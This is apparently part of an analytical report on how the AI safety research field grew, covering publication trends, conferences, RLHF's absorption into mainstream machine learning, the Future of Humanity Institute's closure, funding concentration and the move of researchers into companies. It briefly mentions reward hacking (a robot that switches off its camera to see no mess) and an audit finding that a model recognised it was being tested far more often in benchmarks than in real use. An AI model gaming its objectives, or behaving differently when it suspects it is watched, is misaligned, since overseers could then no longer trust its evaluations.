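| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

The counts for mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations behind a model's behaviour, depend heavily on the search terms. An earlier search included the word "interpretability" alone, which matched a great deal of ordinary machine learning research. Removing that term cut the count severalfold. The author treats the series as proxies for attention, and their changes over time are more informative than their absolute size.

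### Puerto Rico and *Concrete Problems*

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute kept the press out and barred participants from repeating others' remarks without permission. The conference led to a list of research priorities and an open letter. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), funded the meeting.

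CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 early signatories. They included the president of AAAI (the main American association of AI researchers), all three founders of DeepMind, a research director at Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bostrom and Muehlhauser signed too. This is close to what Frickel and Gross would expect of a successful movement: prestigious supporters, a place to meet recruits and a message that few engineers could object to. The letter called for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, which an engineer could support without believing that AI might kill everyone.

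Publications did rise after the conference. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015. They counted work on AI ethics and policy as well as technical work, and most of the growth came from research on making systems explainable. They attribute the growth mainly to applications in areas such as medicine and transport. Ethics papers had been rising quickly since 2010, five years before the conference. There were still few papers on reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, or on interruptibility, the problem of building systems that people can safely stop.

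The best evidence that the Puerto Rico conference had an effect is the growth of research on value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue human values. Juric and colleagues describe this research as growing suddenly from obscurity. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that publications in all five of the AI subfields it covers accelerated after 2015, probably because of advances in deep learning and larger datasets. We would therefore expect AI safety research to have accelerated from 2015 even without the conference. The conference may have affected who took up the subject and how they described it, but total paper counts can't show whether it did.

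*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, turned broad worries about AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. It used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising systems when human attention is scarce, exploring safely while learning, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

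Three years later, in 2019, the leading conferences still accepted hardly any papers on AI safety in the narrow sense, and Juric and colleagues still described safe exploration, changed conditions and reward hacking as emerging topics. But they used all three as search categories, so the paper's way of dividing up the subject had caught on before the volume of research grew. Some of the problems were older than the paper, and researchers who had long worked on safe exploration could now describe their work as AI safety without changing it.

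### The dip of 2020

Research on existential risk dipped in 2020, while AI research as a whole kept growing. Jehn and colleagues suggest two ways COVID-19 could have caused the dip. Some researchers may have written about pandemics instead of their usual subjects, which would explain why only the pandemic cluster grew. Others may have spent the year on work outside academia, such as advising governments, which would explain why the total fell. In the life sciences, papers on COVID-19 likewise increased rapidly in 2020 while papers on other topics declined.

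The pandemic provides better evidence of cause than the timing of the Puerto Rico conference, because it apparently moved different parts of the literature in opposite directions. A general disruption of academic life would have reduced work on pandemics too. The evidence is still weak, because the smaller clusters contain only a few papers a year and a handful of delays could make one shrink. Yearly totals also don't show whether the same people changed subject. Comparing each author's papers from before and after 2020 would show whether they did.

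The review also describes a cluster of research on food security that fits the contagion model well. The field's foundational works directly inspired this cluster, and the two groups still draw on many of the same references. Researchers in many other disciplines mention existential risk only as a point for discussion, so in the model's terms they have encountered the idea but not adopted it.

### ChatGPT

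OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the three years before that, the number of safety papers at the leading conferences had grown by about 75% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 256 in 2025, roughly a third of the actual number. The combined preprint search also shows faster growth after the release, from 22% in 2022 to 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024.

ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the acceleration in research. It showed that language models were useful to millions of people, which made the models' failures matter more and gave researchers an obvious system to test. But in 2023 OpenAI also released GPT-4, Meta released language models that academics could run themselves and examine internally, and the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes. Any of these could have increased the number of papers, and some might not have happened without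 ChatGPT. Research on at least one topic was growing quickly before ChatGPT. The number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability doubled between 2020 and 2021, after Olah and his collaborators published a series of articles on the subject, then grew by only 17% in 2022.

The growth in 2023 probably came more from machine-learning researchers who already had the skills than from people who first entered research after ChatGPT. In the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied, researchers took an average of 1.4 to 5 years to publish on an idea after first meeting it. If AI safety were similar, most of the newcomers would have published too late to explain the growth. Research on carbon nanotubes grew in a similar way, because hundreds of scientists were already studying related forms of carbon when the field took off.

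The falling share of conference papers with links to dedicated safety organisations also suggests that the field drew in outsiders. The contagion model could still be right, because a contact could be a conversation with a colleague or even a paper read online. A proper test of the model would check whether newcomers had previously worked with people who published on safety.

### How a safety topic becomes ordinary machine learning

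Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play computer games. One aim was to avoid the harm that a badly specified goal can cause.

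The same method makes a language model much more pleasant to use. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, but people who compare outputs prefer an answer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it for their products. Researchers then had commercial reasons to make the method cheaper and more reliable, whether or not they cared about safety.

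Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, they grew more than sixfold, while preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which ChatGPT did not depend on, grew by 54%. This difference is stronger evidence that ChatGPT drove the growth than the date alone, because the rise was steepest for the method ChatGPT had made famous. Some of the increase comes from new vocabulary, though. The search includes "DPO" (direct preference optimization), which researchers introduced in May 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF, so no 2021 paper could have matched that term.

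By 2025, the RLHF count was almost half as large as the count for the combined safety search. The two searches use different phrases, so one count isn't a subset of the other, but the comparison shows how much the field's measured size depends on whether RLHF research counts as safety. Including all of it would count a great deal of product engineering as safety research, but leaving it out would exclude a safety method once it became successful.

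The genealogy's author calls this absorption and distinguishes it from a topic fading away. The two can look alike in a list of institutions and milestones. In the event table, work on reward models appears to stop in 2017, although papers on the same technique multiplied under the name RLHF. By contrast, agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, lost its central place in the field. MIRI, its main home, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

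Mechanistic interpretability might be at an earlier stage of absorption. Its preprints rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, an average increase of about 81% a year. The genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for it, which is too little to have paid for all this work, so companies, universities and broader grants must have covered much of the cost. The resources that Frickel and Gross consider essential can therefore come from organisations that were never part of the original movement.

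### Public warnings and submission deadlines

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Frickel and Gross's terms, their signatures are a clear case of support from high-status people.

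Safety papers at the leading conferences roughly doubled in 2023, but the statement cannot have caused that increase. Submissions closed in September 2022 for ICLR, in January 2023 for ICML and about two weeks before the statement appeared for NeurIPS. The ICLR papers also predate ChatGPT. ICLR 2024 was the first of these conferences whose papers the statement could have influenced, so any effect would be in the much larger increase of 2024, where it cannot be separated from the effects of ChatGPT and other events of 2023. Monthly preprint counts would be a better test, because researchers can post a preprint on the day they finish it.

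The same delay matters even more for 2026, because two results from that year are obvious subjects for new papers. In April the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a 32-step network attack in one of the institute's tests. In May Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. An audit using this method found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real-world use.

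Neither can explain why safety's share of accepted papers rose again in 2026, because researchers submitted their papers for that year's ICLR and ICML between September 2025 and January 2026. The NeurIPS 2026 deadline, in May, was too early for most responses to the April results and for any response to the incidents and warnings of that summer. ICLR 2027 will be the first of these conferences that could show a reaction to the summer's events.

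### Concern about catastrophe or new labels

Some researchers who publish safety papers fear a catastrophe, while others want products that work properly or have given existing research a more fashionable name. Growth in safety papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more researchers fear a catastrophe. The broadest counts also include a lot of older work. Among the papers that Juric and colleagues counted as AI safety, 929 had fuzzy systems as a keyword. This is a decades-old technique for reasoning with imprecise categories, and many of its users value it because people can read its rules. Most of them probably didn't think of themselves as AI safety researchers.

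Renaming is a weaker explanation for the growth of the narrower counts. The language model that classified conference papers applied the same definition to every year, so it could have recognised relevant work from 2019 under another name, but it found very little. But it relied on titles and abstracts. Someone who presented a technique for resisting corrupted inputs in 2019 might now present a similar one as a defence against people who trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice. The classifier could then count only the second paper, although the method had hardly changed.

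Work on AI risk can also lose the "safety" label. In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If researchers drop the word too, a search for "AI safety" will miss some of their work and may show a decline even though research has grown.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. These shares imply about 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025. The paper defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, much like the narrow count at three conferences. The two counts found similar results, which makes it less likely that the growth comes from one model's errors.

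Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Silva argues that political influence and money have made safety the dominant way of judging AI, at the expense of people whom existing systems harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities, which is strong evidence that safety research rarely studies racial harm. The evidence that safety research took attention from ethics is weaker, because the number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled and ethics research could have grown even as its share fell. The low figure for social harms also doesn't establish what motivates safety researchers, since someone who fears extinction may write an abstract about a neural network's internal workings without mentioning people.

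Another criticism is that some research counted as safety mainly makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. For example, a larger model might do better on a test of whether its answers are true simply because it knows more. A company could then present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

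The finding concerns benchmarks, so it doesn't show what proportion of safety papers deserve the charge. A safety improvement can still have value when it correlates highly with capabilities, since a more capable model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer in that respect. But the improvement might have happened without any safety research. *Safetywashing* proposes counting a research goal as safety only if progress on it can be measured separately from general capabilities. Much of the work on RLHF might not qualify under that rule, because the training that makes a model better behaved also makes it more useful.

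## Research centres and the money behind them

Most conference papers on AI safety now come from researchers with no visible link to a safety organisation, but for years the study of existential risk depended on a handful of small centres and their few donors. The best known centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), started in 2005 with three years of funding and grew to about 40 staff. It closed on 16 April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

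### How a centre starts and stays open

A centre usually begins with a founder who wants to study something that no department covers. The founder needs a host, normally a university department, to employ staff, hold grants and lend its name to the work. A first gift then pays a few salaries for a few years. Before that money and their contracts run out, staff have to produce work that persuades the donor to renew or attracts another donor. The host, as the employer, can still refuse to hire or keep staff even when a donor is willing to pay.

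FHI went through all of these steps. Nick Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid to start FHI.

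Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that Martin's initial funding came to £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Ordinary academic funders would have been unlikely to fund the institute, because they prefer subjects with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI's subject had none of these.

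FHI hired people for two or three years at a time. Sandberg says dismissing anyone at Oxford is basically impossible, so short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

### From human enhancement to AI

In its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. From 2006 to 2008 the EU funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's minds and bodies. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done more for the grants than for the institute's own aims. He quotes a complaint that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a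 result.

Existential risk soon became one of FHI's main interests. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited the book of that name. The next year he began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

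Funding still drew the institute into other kinds of work. Amlin, a company that insures insurers, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on a danger in its own industry. Nearly all insurers use the same few models of catastrophes, so one mistake in a model could hurt many firms at once. Sandberg calls this work useful but not a natural fit. In his breakdown for 2005 to 2016, 20% of FHI's funding came from Amlin, 20% from private donors and 60% from the Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's gift. The amounts he lists total a little over £4 million and apparently exclude research grants such as the EU money.

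Much larger sums arrived after *Superintelligence*. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Those two grants together were about three and a half times the total in Sandberg's breakdown of the earlier years.

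Staff could now set up their own teams. Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance in 2017, and another group worked on biological risks. From 2018 FHI also offered young researchers two-year posts and gave scholarships to Oxford doctoral students. Its publications from this period include a survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people, Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. During the pandemic, its researchers contributed to a widely cited paper in *Science* on which government measures had slowed COVID-19.

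### The hiring freeze and the closure

In 2020 FHI lost permission to hire staff or raise money. Sandberg attributes both freezes to the philosophy faculty. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university and says negotiation eased it from time to time.

A hiring freeze alone can almost close a centre whose staff are on short contracts. If a centre has 40 people on three-year contracts, extends 30% of them as they end and hires no one new, it would have 12 people left after three years. FHI declined in much the same way. By June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

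In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could spend it.

The delays also prevented some of the institute's research. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

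Oxford has said very little about why FHI closed. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, traced the closure to decisions by the faculty. The university told the site that it had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but its statement, reproduced in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, gives no reason. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received another general statement. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who reported that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

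That reason is plausible. By Ough's account, FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, and the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring the grant was meant to fund. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

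People who worked at FHI put some of the blame on the institute itself. Sandberg writes that it invested too little in university politics and only partly managed to replace its informal structure as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

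In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The controversy can't explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years before the apology. It might have influenced the closure, but Bostrom says the university told him it had not.

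His suspension left FHI without a director for months while its future was in doubt. Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. None of these plans worked out, and staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, and Ough relied heavily on former staff. Insiders' criticism of their own institute is probably the most reliable part, because they had reasons to play it down. That criticism doesn't settle whether the faculty was hostile to FHI, as many FHI staff believed, or simply couldn't cope with it.

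### Where FHI's people went

FHI's largest team, the AI governance programme, left Oxford in 2021, three years before FHI closed, to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the 2025 headcount of safety organisations, it had about as many staff as FHI had at its peak.

Most of the senior researchers Ough traced in 2024 had stayed close to their old subjects. Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, continued to study AI strategy. Bostrom left Oxford. Some researchers had already moved to AI companies. One of them was Jan Leike, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

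### Other centres and what became of them

Five other centres show how much hosts and funding can vary.

| Centre | Founder and year | Host | Known funding | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, 2011 | None (independent non-profit) | Grants and donations | No known closure |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, 2012 | University of Cambridge | Private donors; $1 million from the Future of Life Institute | Active, with a new director |
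| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell, 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy at the start | Active in late 2025; no known closure |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Hilary Greaves (first director), 2018 | University of Oxford | Open Philanthropy, including £2.4 million for operating costs | Closed at the end of July 2025 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Jason Matheny, 2019 | Georgetown University | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | No known closure |

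CSER is the closest to FHI in subject, and its first executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI's administration. CSER has survived the departure of a director, which FHI never had to do. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *University of Cambridge*, its $1 million grant paid for a five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. He left before the five years were up. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, an article about a private donor to CSER, calls him the former director, and a university news item in May 2026 named S. M. Amadae as the new one.

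CSER may also have a more suitable host than FHI did. It is one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which studies how technology changes societies. A centre on existential risk is less unusual there than FHI was among philosophers.

GPI took a more conventional approach than FHI. It studied how to do the most good, and its researchers wrote for peer-reviewed journals in philosophy, economics and psychology. Greaves led it for its first few years. Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. Alumni of GPI's training programme for future doctoral students in economics went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT.

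In November 2024 Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a comparable centre that had survived the bureaucracy of the same philosophy faculty, but GPI closed eight months later. Its website gives the date but no reason, so the university, the funders or the staff could have decided to close it. Whatever the reason, GPI is no longer evidence that conventional academic work is enough to keep such a centre open at Oxford.

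The status of the other three, GCRI, CHAI and CSET, is less certain. The genealogy of AI safety records no closure for any of them up to June 2026, but this is weak evidence that they are still open, because it also omits GPI's closure. The only three closures it lists are those of FHI, an OpenAI team and the FTX Future Fund. CHAI still had technical staff in late 2025. CSET runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, whose published figures go up to 2024, so CSET was still operating at the end of that year or later.

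GCRI is not part of a university, so no university can impose a freeze on it, but it also can't rely on a university's name or administrators. Teams that want to leave a host university face the same trade-off. The AI governance team left FHI in 2021 and grew, while the rest of FHI shrank. This comparison favours leaving, although the team may have had better prospects to begin with, since its subject was becoming popular with governments.

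### What the grants add up to

The genealogy's author also added up 79 grants and budgets for AI safety, with a total of $763.6 million. The largest funders were:

| Funder | Total, in millions of dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 176.8 | Individual grants |
| UK AI Security Institute | 159.0 | Mostly an announced budget |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 | Yearly totals, 2020–2025 |
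| ARIA, a British research agency | 74.0 | An announced programme budget |
| Future of Life Institute | 39.0 | Individual grants |
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | An announced budget over five years |
| US National Science Foundation | 20.0 | A research programme; $5 million overlaps with Open Philanthropy |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | An announced budget over four years |
| FTX Future Fund | 18.7 | Grants from February to August 2022 |
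| Eleven others | 75.8 | Mixed |

Three funders account for 63% of the money, and Open Philanthropy alone for 23%. Its real share is probably larger, because the itemised figure includes only some of its grants. Open Philanthropy's own yearly totals for AI safety add up to about $304.5 million. Using that total instead would raise its share to roughly a third of all the money and more than half of the philanthropic part.

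The table combines money funders have paid with money they have only promised. Philanthropists account for $415 million, governments for $339 million and companies for $9 million. But about three quarters of the government money comes from announced budgets, some spread over four or five years. Without those budgets, the government share would fall from 44% to about 16%. The author's claim that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023 therefore depends on counting these budgets as money already spent.

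Philanthropic grants can go unspent too. The amount of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was a maximum, and a large part of it depended on successful hiring, which the hiring freezes then prevented. The figures for GPI are firmer. Open Philanthropy lists two grants for its operating costs, worth £2,395,000 ($3,078,461 at the time), far less than the $55 million for CSET.

The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what universities pay their professors. It also excludes about $268 million invested in safety start-ups, because the investors expect a return. The concentration among funders is therefore measured only across grants and public programmes, which matter most to independent centres.

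### Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, made up more than two-thirds of the 2017 total. That grant and the CSET grant came to $85 million, equal to nearly half of Open Philanthropy's itemised total.

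More recent figures are harder to compare. The grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety in 2024, while Open Philanthropy has given a figure of about $50 million. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and reorganised into 13 themed funds, each open to several donors. The reorganisation will make the field less dependent on one fortune only if many other donors join.

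The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. It gave $5.5 million in 2020, $42.3 million in 2023 and $34.9 million in 2025. The genealogy lists another $5 million under Tallinn's own name, so two of its funders draw largely on the same person's money. The genealogy's figure for the fund may also be too high, because the fund supports some work outside AI safety and the yearly totals don't count that work separately.

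### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field seemed to have gained a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. Between February and August the fund made named grants totalling $18.7 million for AI safety, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. Ough describes FHI's staff and their neighbours travelling back and forth that summer to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning more.

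The exchange collapsed in November 2022. The grants stopped, and some recipients had to give money back. The genealogy contrasts the $18.7 million with about $160 million that the fund had pledged, but the comparison may be misleading because the smaller figure counts only AI safety, while the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

The grants the fund paid out make up only 2.5% of the itemised total, so the collapse damaged the field's plans more than its existing income. Redwood also had grants from Open Philanthropy worth $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. A group that had hired staff expecting FTX money and had no other large donor would have been in much more trouble.

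### Government money since 2023

Governments became large funders in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. ARIA later committed £59 million to research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and Canada, Australia and the EU set up their own programmes.

This money mostly funds public institutes and particular programmes, so it doesn't directly replace the general support that kept FHI going. Much of it goes to evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The genealogy lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million since then, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. A philosopher who wants five years to think about existential risk would probably still need a private donor.

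### Whether one donor made the field possible or shaped it

FHI's history supports the claim that a large donor made the field possible. Before Open Philanthropy funded it, the institute took on insurance research to pay its bills. Afterwards it could hire across several subjects and train newcomers, and Sandberg says the generous, unrestricted money let it expand its research where it thought it could do the most good. CHAI and CSET both started with large grants from Open Philanthropy. Hardly any other funder offered comparable sums for this work in the late 2010s.

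But the field already existed when that money arrived. FHI had published *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *Superintelligence* with help from Martin and other donors, and CSER and GCRI were already open. Most of the growth in conference papers since then has come from outside the dedicated safety organisations, although Open Philanthropy is still the philanthropic funder that conference papers acknowledge most often. The claim therefore fits the years from about 2015 to 2022 best, and applies more to independent centres than to machine-learning research.

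Funders can shape research by attaching conditions to their money, as Amlin and the EU did at FHI. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute large grants with far fewer restrictions.

A donor can also shape a field without attaching conditions to its grants, by choosing whom to support. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy as aligned with FHI's mission, and a foundation that picks groups whose priorities it shares has no need to instruct them. FHI had turned to AI by 2011, six years before its first major grant from Open Philanthropy, so the money didn't cause that change. Open Philanthropy's grants could still have affected the wider field, because groups with agendas the donor favoured could hire and others could not. The genealogy offers the interpretation that donors lost interest in agent foundations once large language models made experiments possible, but researchers may have lost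 interest for the same reason.

While Open Philanthropy was paying many of GPI's bills, GPI researchers published papers arguing against a rapid takeoff in machine intelligence and against common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy evidently didn't require the researchers it funded to agree with its conclusions. Its funding may still have influenced which questions philosophers thought worth answering, since both the papers and the arguments they dispute concern existential risk.

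Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly with hardly any grants of its own, which is evidence against donors strongly influencing which topics researchers study, though general grants may have paid for some of the work. Grants for governance research, by contrast, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the growth in publications. We would expect this if donors were building the subject before many academics wanted to study it.

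There is strong evidence that large donors expanded the independent centres, but weaker evidence that they changed what people studied, except where a grant paid for a specific project. Nobody has measured how a donor's choices affect the field as a whole.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The best test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so later differences would mostly be due to the money.

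A hypothetical comparison could follow 50 grant winners and 50 applicants who came close to winning. If 40 of the winners and 10 of the others work on AI safety three years later, the grants brought people into the field or kept them there. If 40 in each group work in the field, but most of the winners study evaluations and most of the others study agent foundations, the grants changed which topics people chose. Both effects could also occur together. Funders would have to release or analyse their own records, because outsiders rarely know which applicants came close.

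Researchers could run a rougher version of the same test on groups funded by the FTX Future Fund. When the fund ended in November 2022, some groups had already received their grants, while others had only a promise. Researchers could follow both for several years and check whether those that lost out closed, found another funder or changed subject. The sample would be small, and the fund may have paid its preferred groups first, which would bias the comparison.

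The new money for evaluations makes it possible to test whether grants steer research without using private records. If they do, the number of papers on evaluations should grow faster than the number of other safety papers over the next few years, especially among grant recipients. Faster growth among researchers without grants would suggest that the subject had become more interesting or urgent for other reasons, such as the release of more capable models.

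## The move of AI safety expertise into companies

AI companies employ some of the largest technical safety teams in the 2025 headcount. They can offer researchers more money and computing power than universities can, along with unreleased models and large teams of engineers. Most data on who moves into companies covers AI research in general, so it gives only a rough idea of what has happened in safety research.

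### Why researchers leave universities

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that companies had come to dominate the computing power, data and skilled people behind modern AI. Thompson told MIT's business school that academics were getting priced out. By their figures, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021. American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI that year, no more than Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

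Those sums cover far more than pay, so they show what companies could afford, not what they offered any one researcher. Salaries are also hard to compare because company staff often receive part of their pay in shares.

Companies also have more computing power than universities. In 2021 companies' image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as universities' models. In Canada, academics' demand for AI chips from the national computing service had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the service could meet only about 20% of that demand.

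Computing power has grown much faster since then. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 every year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Large cloud companies are behind most of that growth. A university that doubled its own computing power every year would still have lost more than three quarters of its share of the world total in three years.

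Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities working alone produced one. The research group Epoch AI counts a model as notable for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. Record performance usually takes a large budget, so the count is a poor measure of academic research on smaller systems. But someone who wants to help build a leading model will almost certainly need to work for a company or with one.

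Early access to models may matter to safety researchers as much as pay. Company staff can examine a model while it is still in training, compare it with earlier versions and change the training if they find a fault. Outsiders can usually study only the finished model, after its release. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model without revealing how it works inside. They withheld the training code for 80.

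Company safety teams have a few dozen people at most. The bigger difference from academia is probably the engineers around them, who can run a large experiment or put a new safeguard into a product. Moving to a company is also a risk for researchers, because the company can dissolve its safety team.

### Where new AI doctorates go

Ahmed and colleagues found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The share kept rising for two more years and then fell. Stanford HAI gives these numbers for the United States and Canada:

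| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI also puts industry's share in 2024 at 62.75%. That figure includes about 17 graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation, so it is not comparable with the 77% for 2022.

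The number of graduates in the table grew by 80 between 2022 and 2024. Academia accounted for 66 of that increase, industry for 8 and government for 6. Stanford HAI's online summary overstates this by attributing all of the growth to academia, and the full report says the pattern challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

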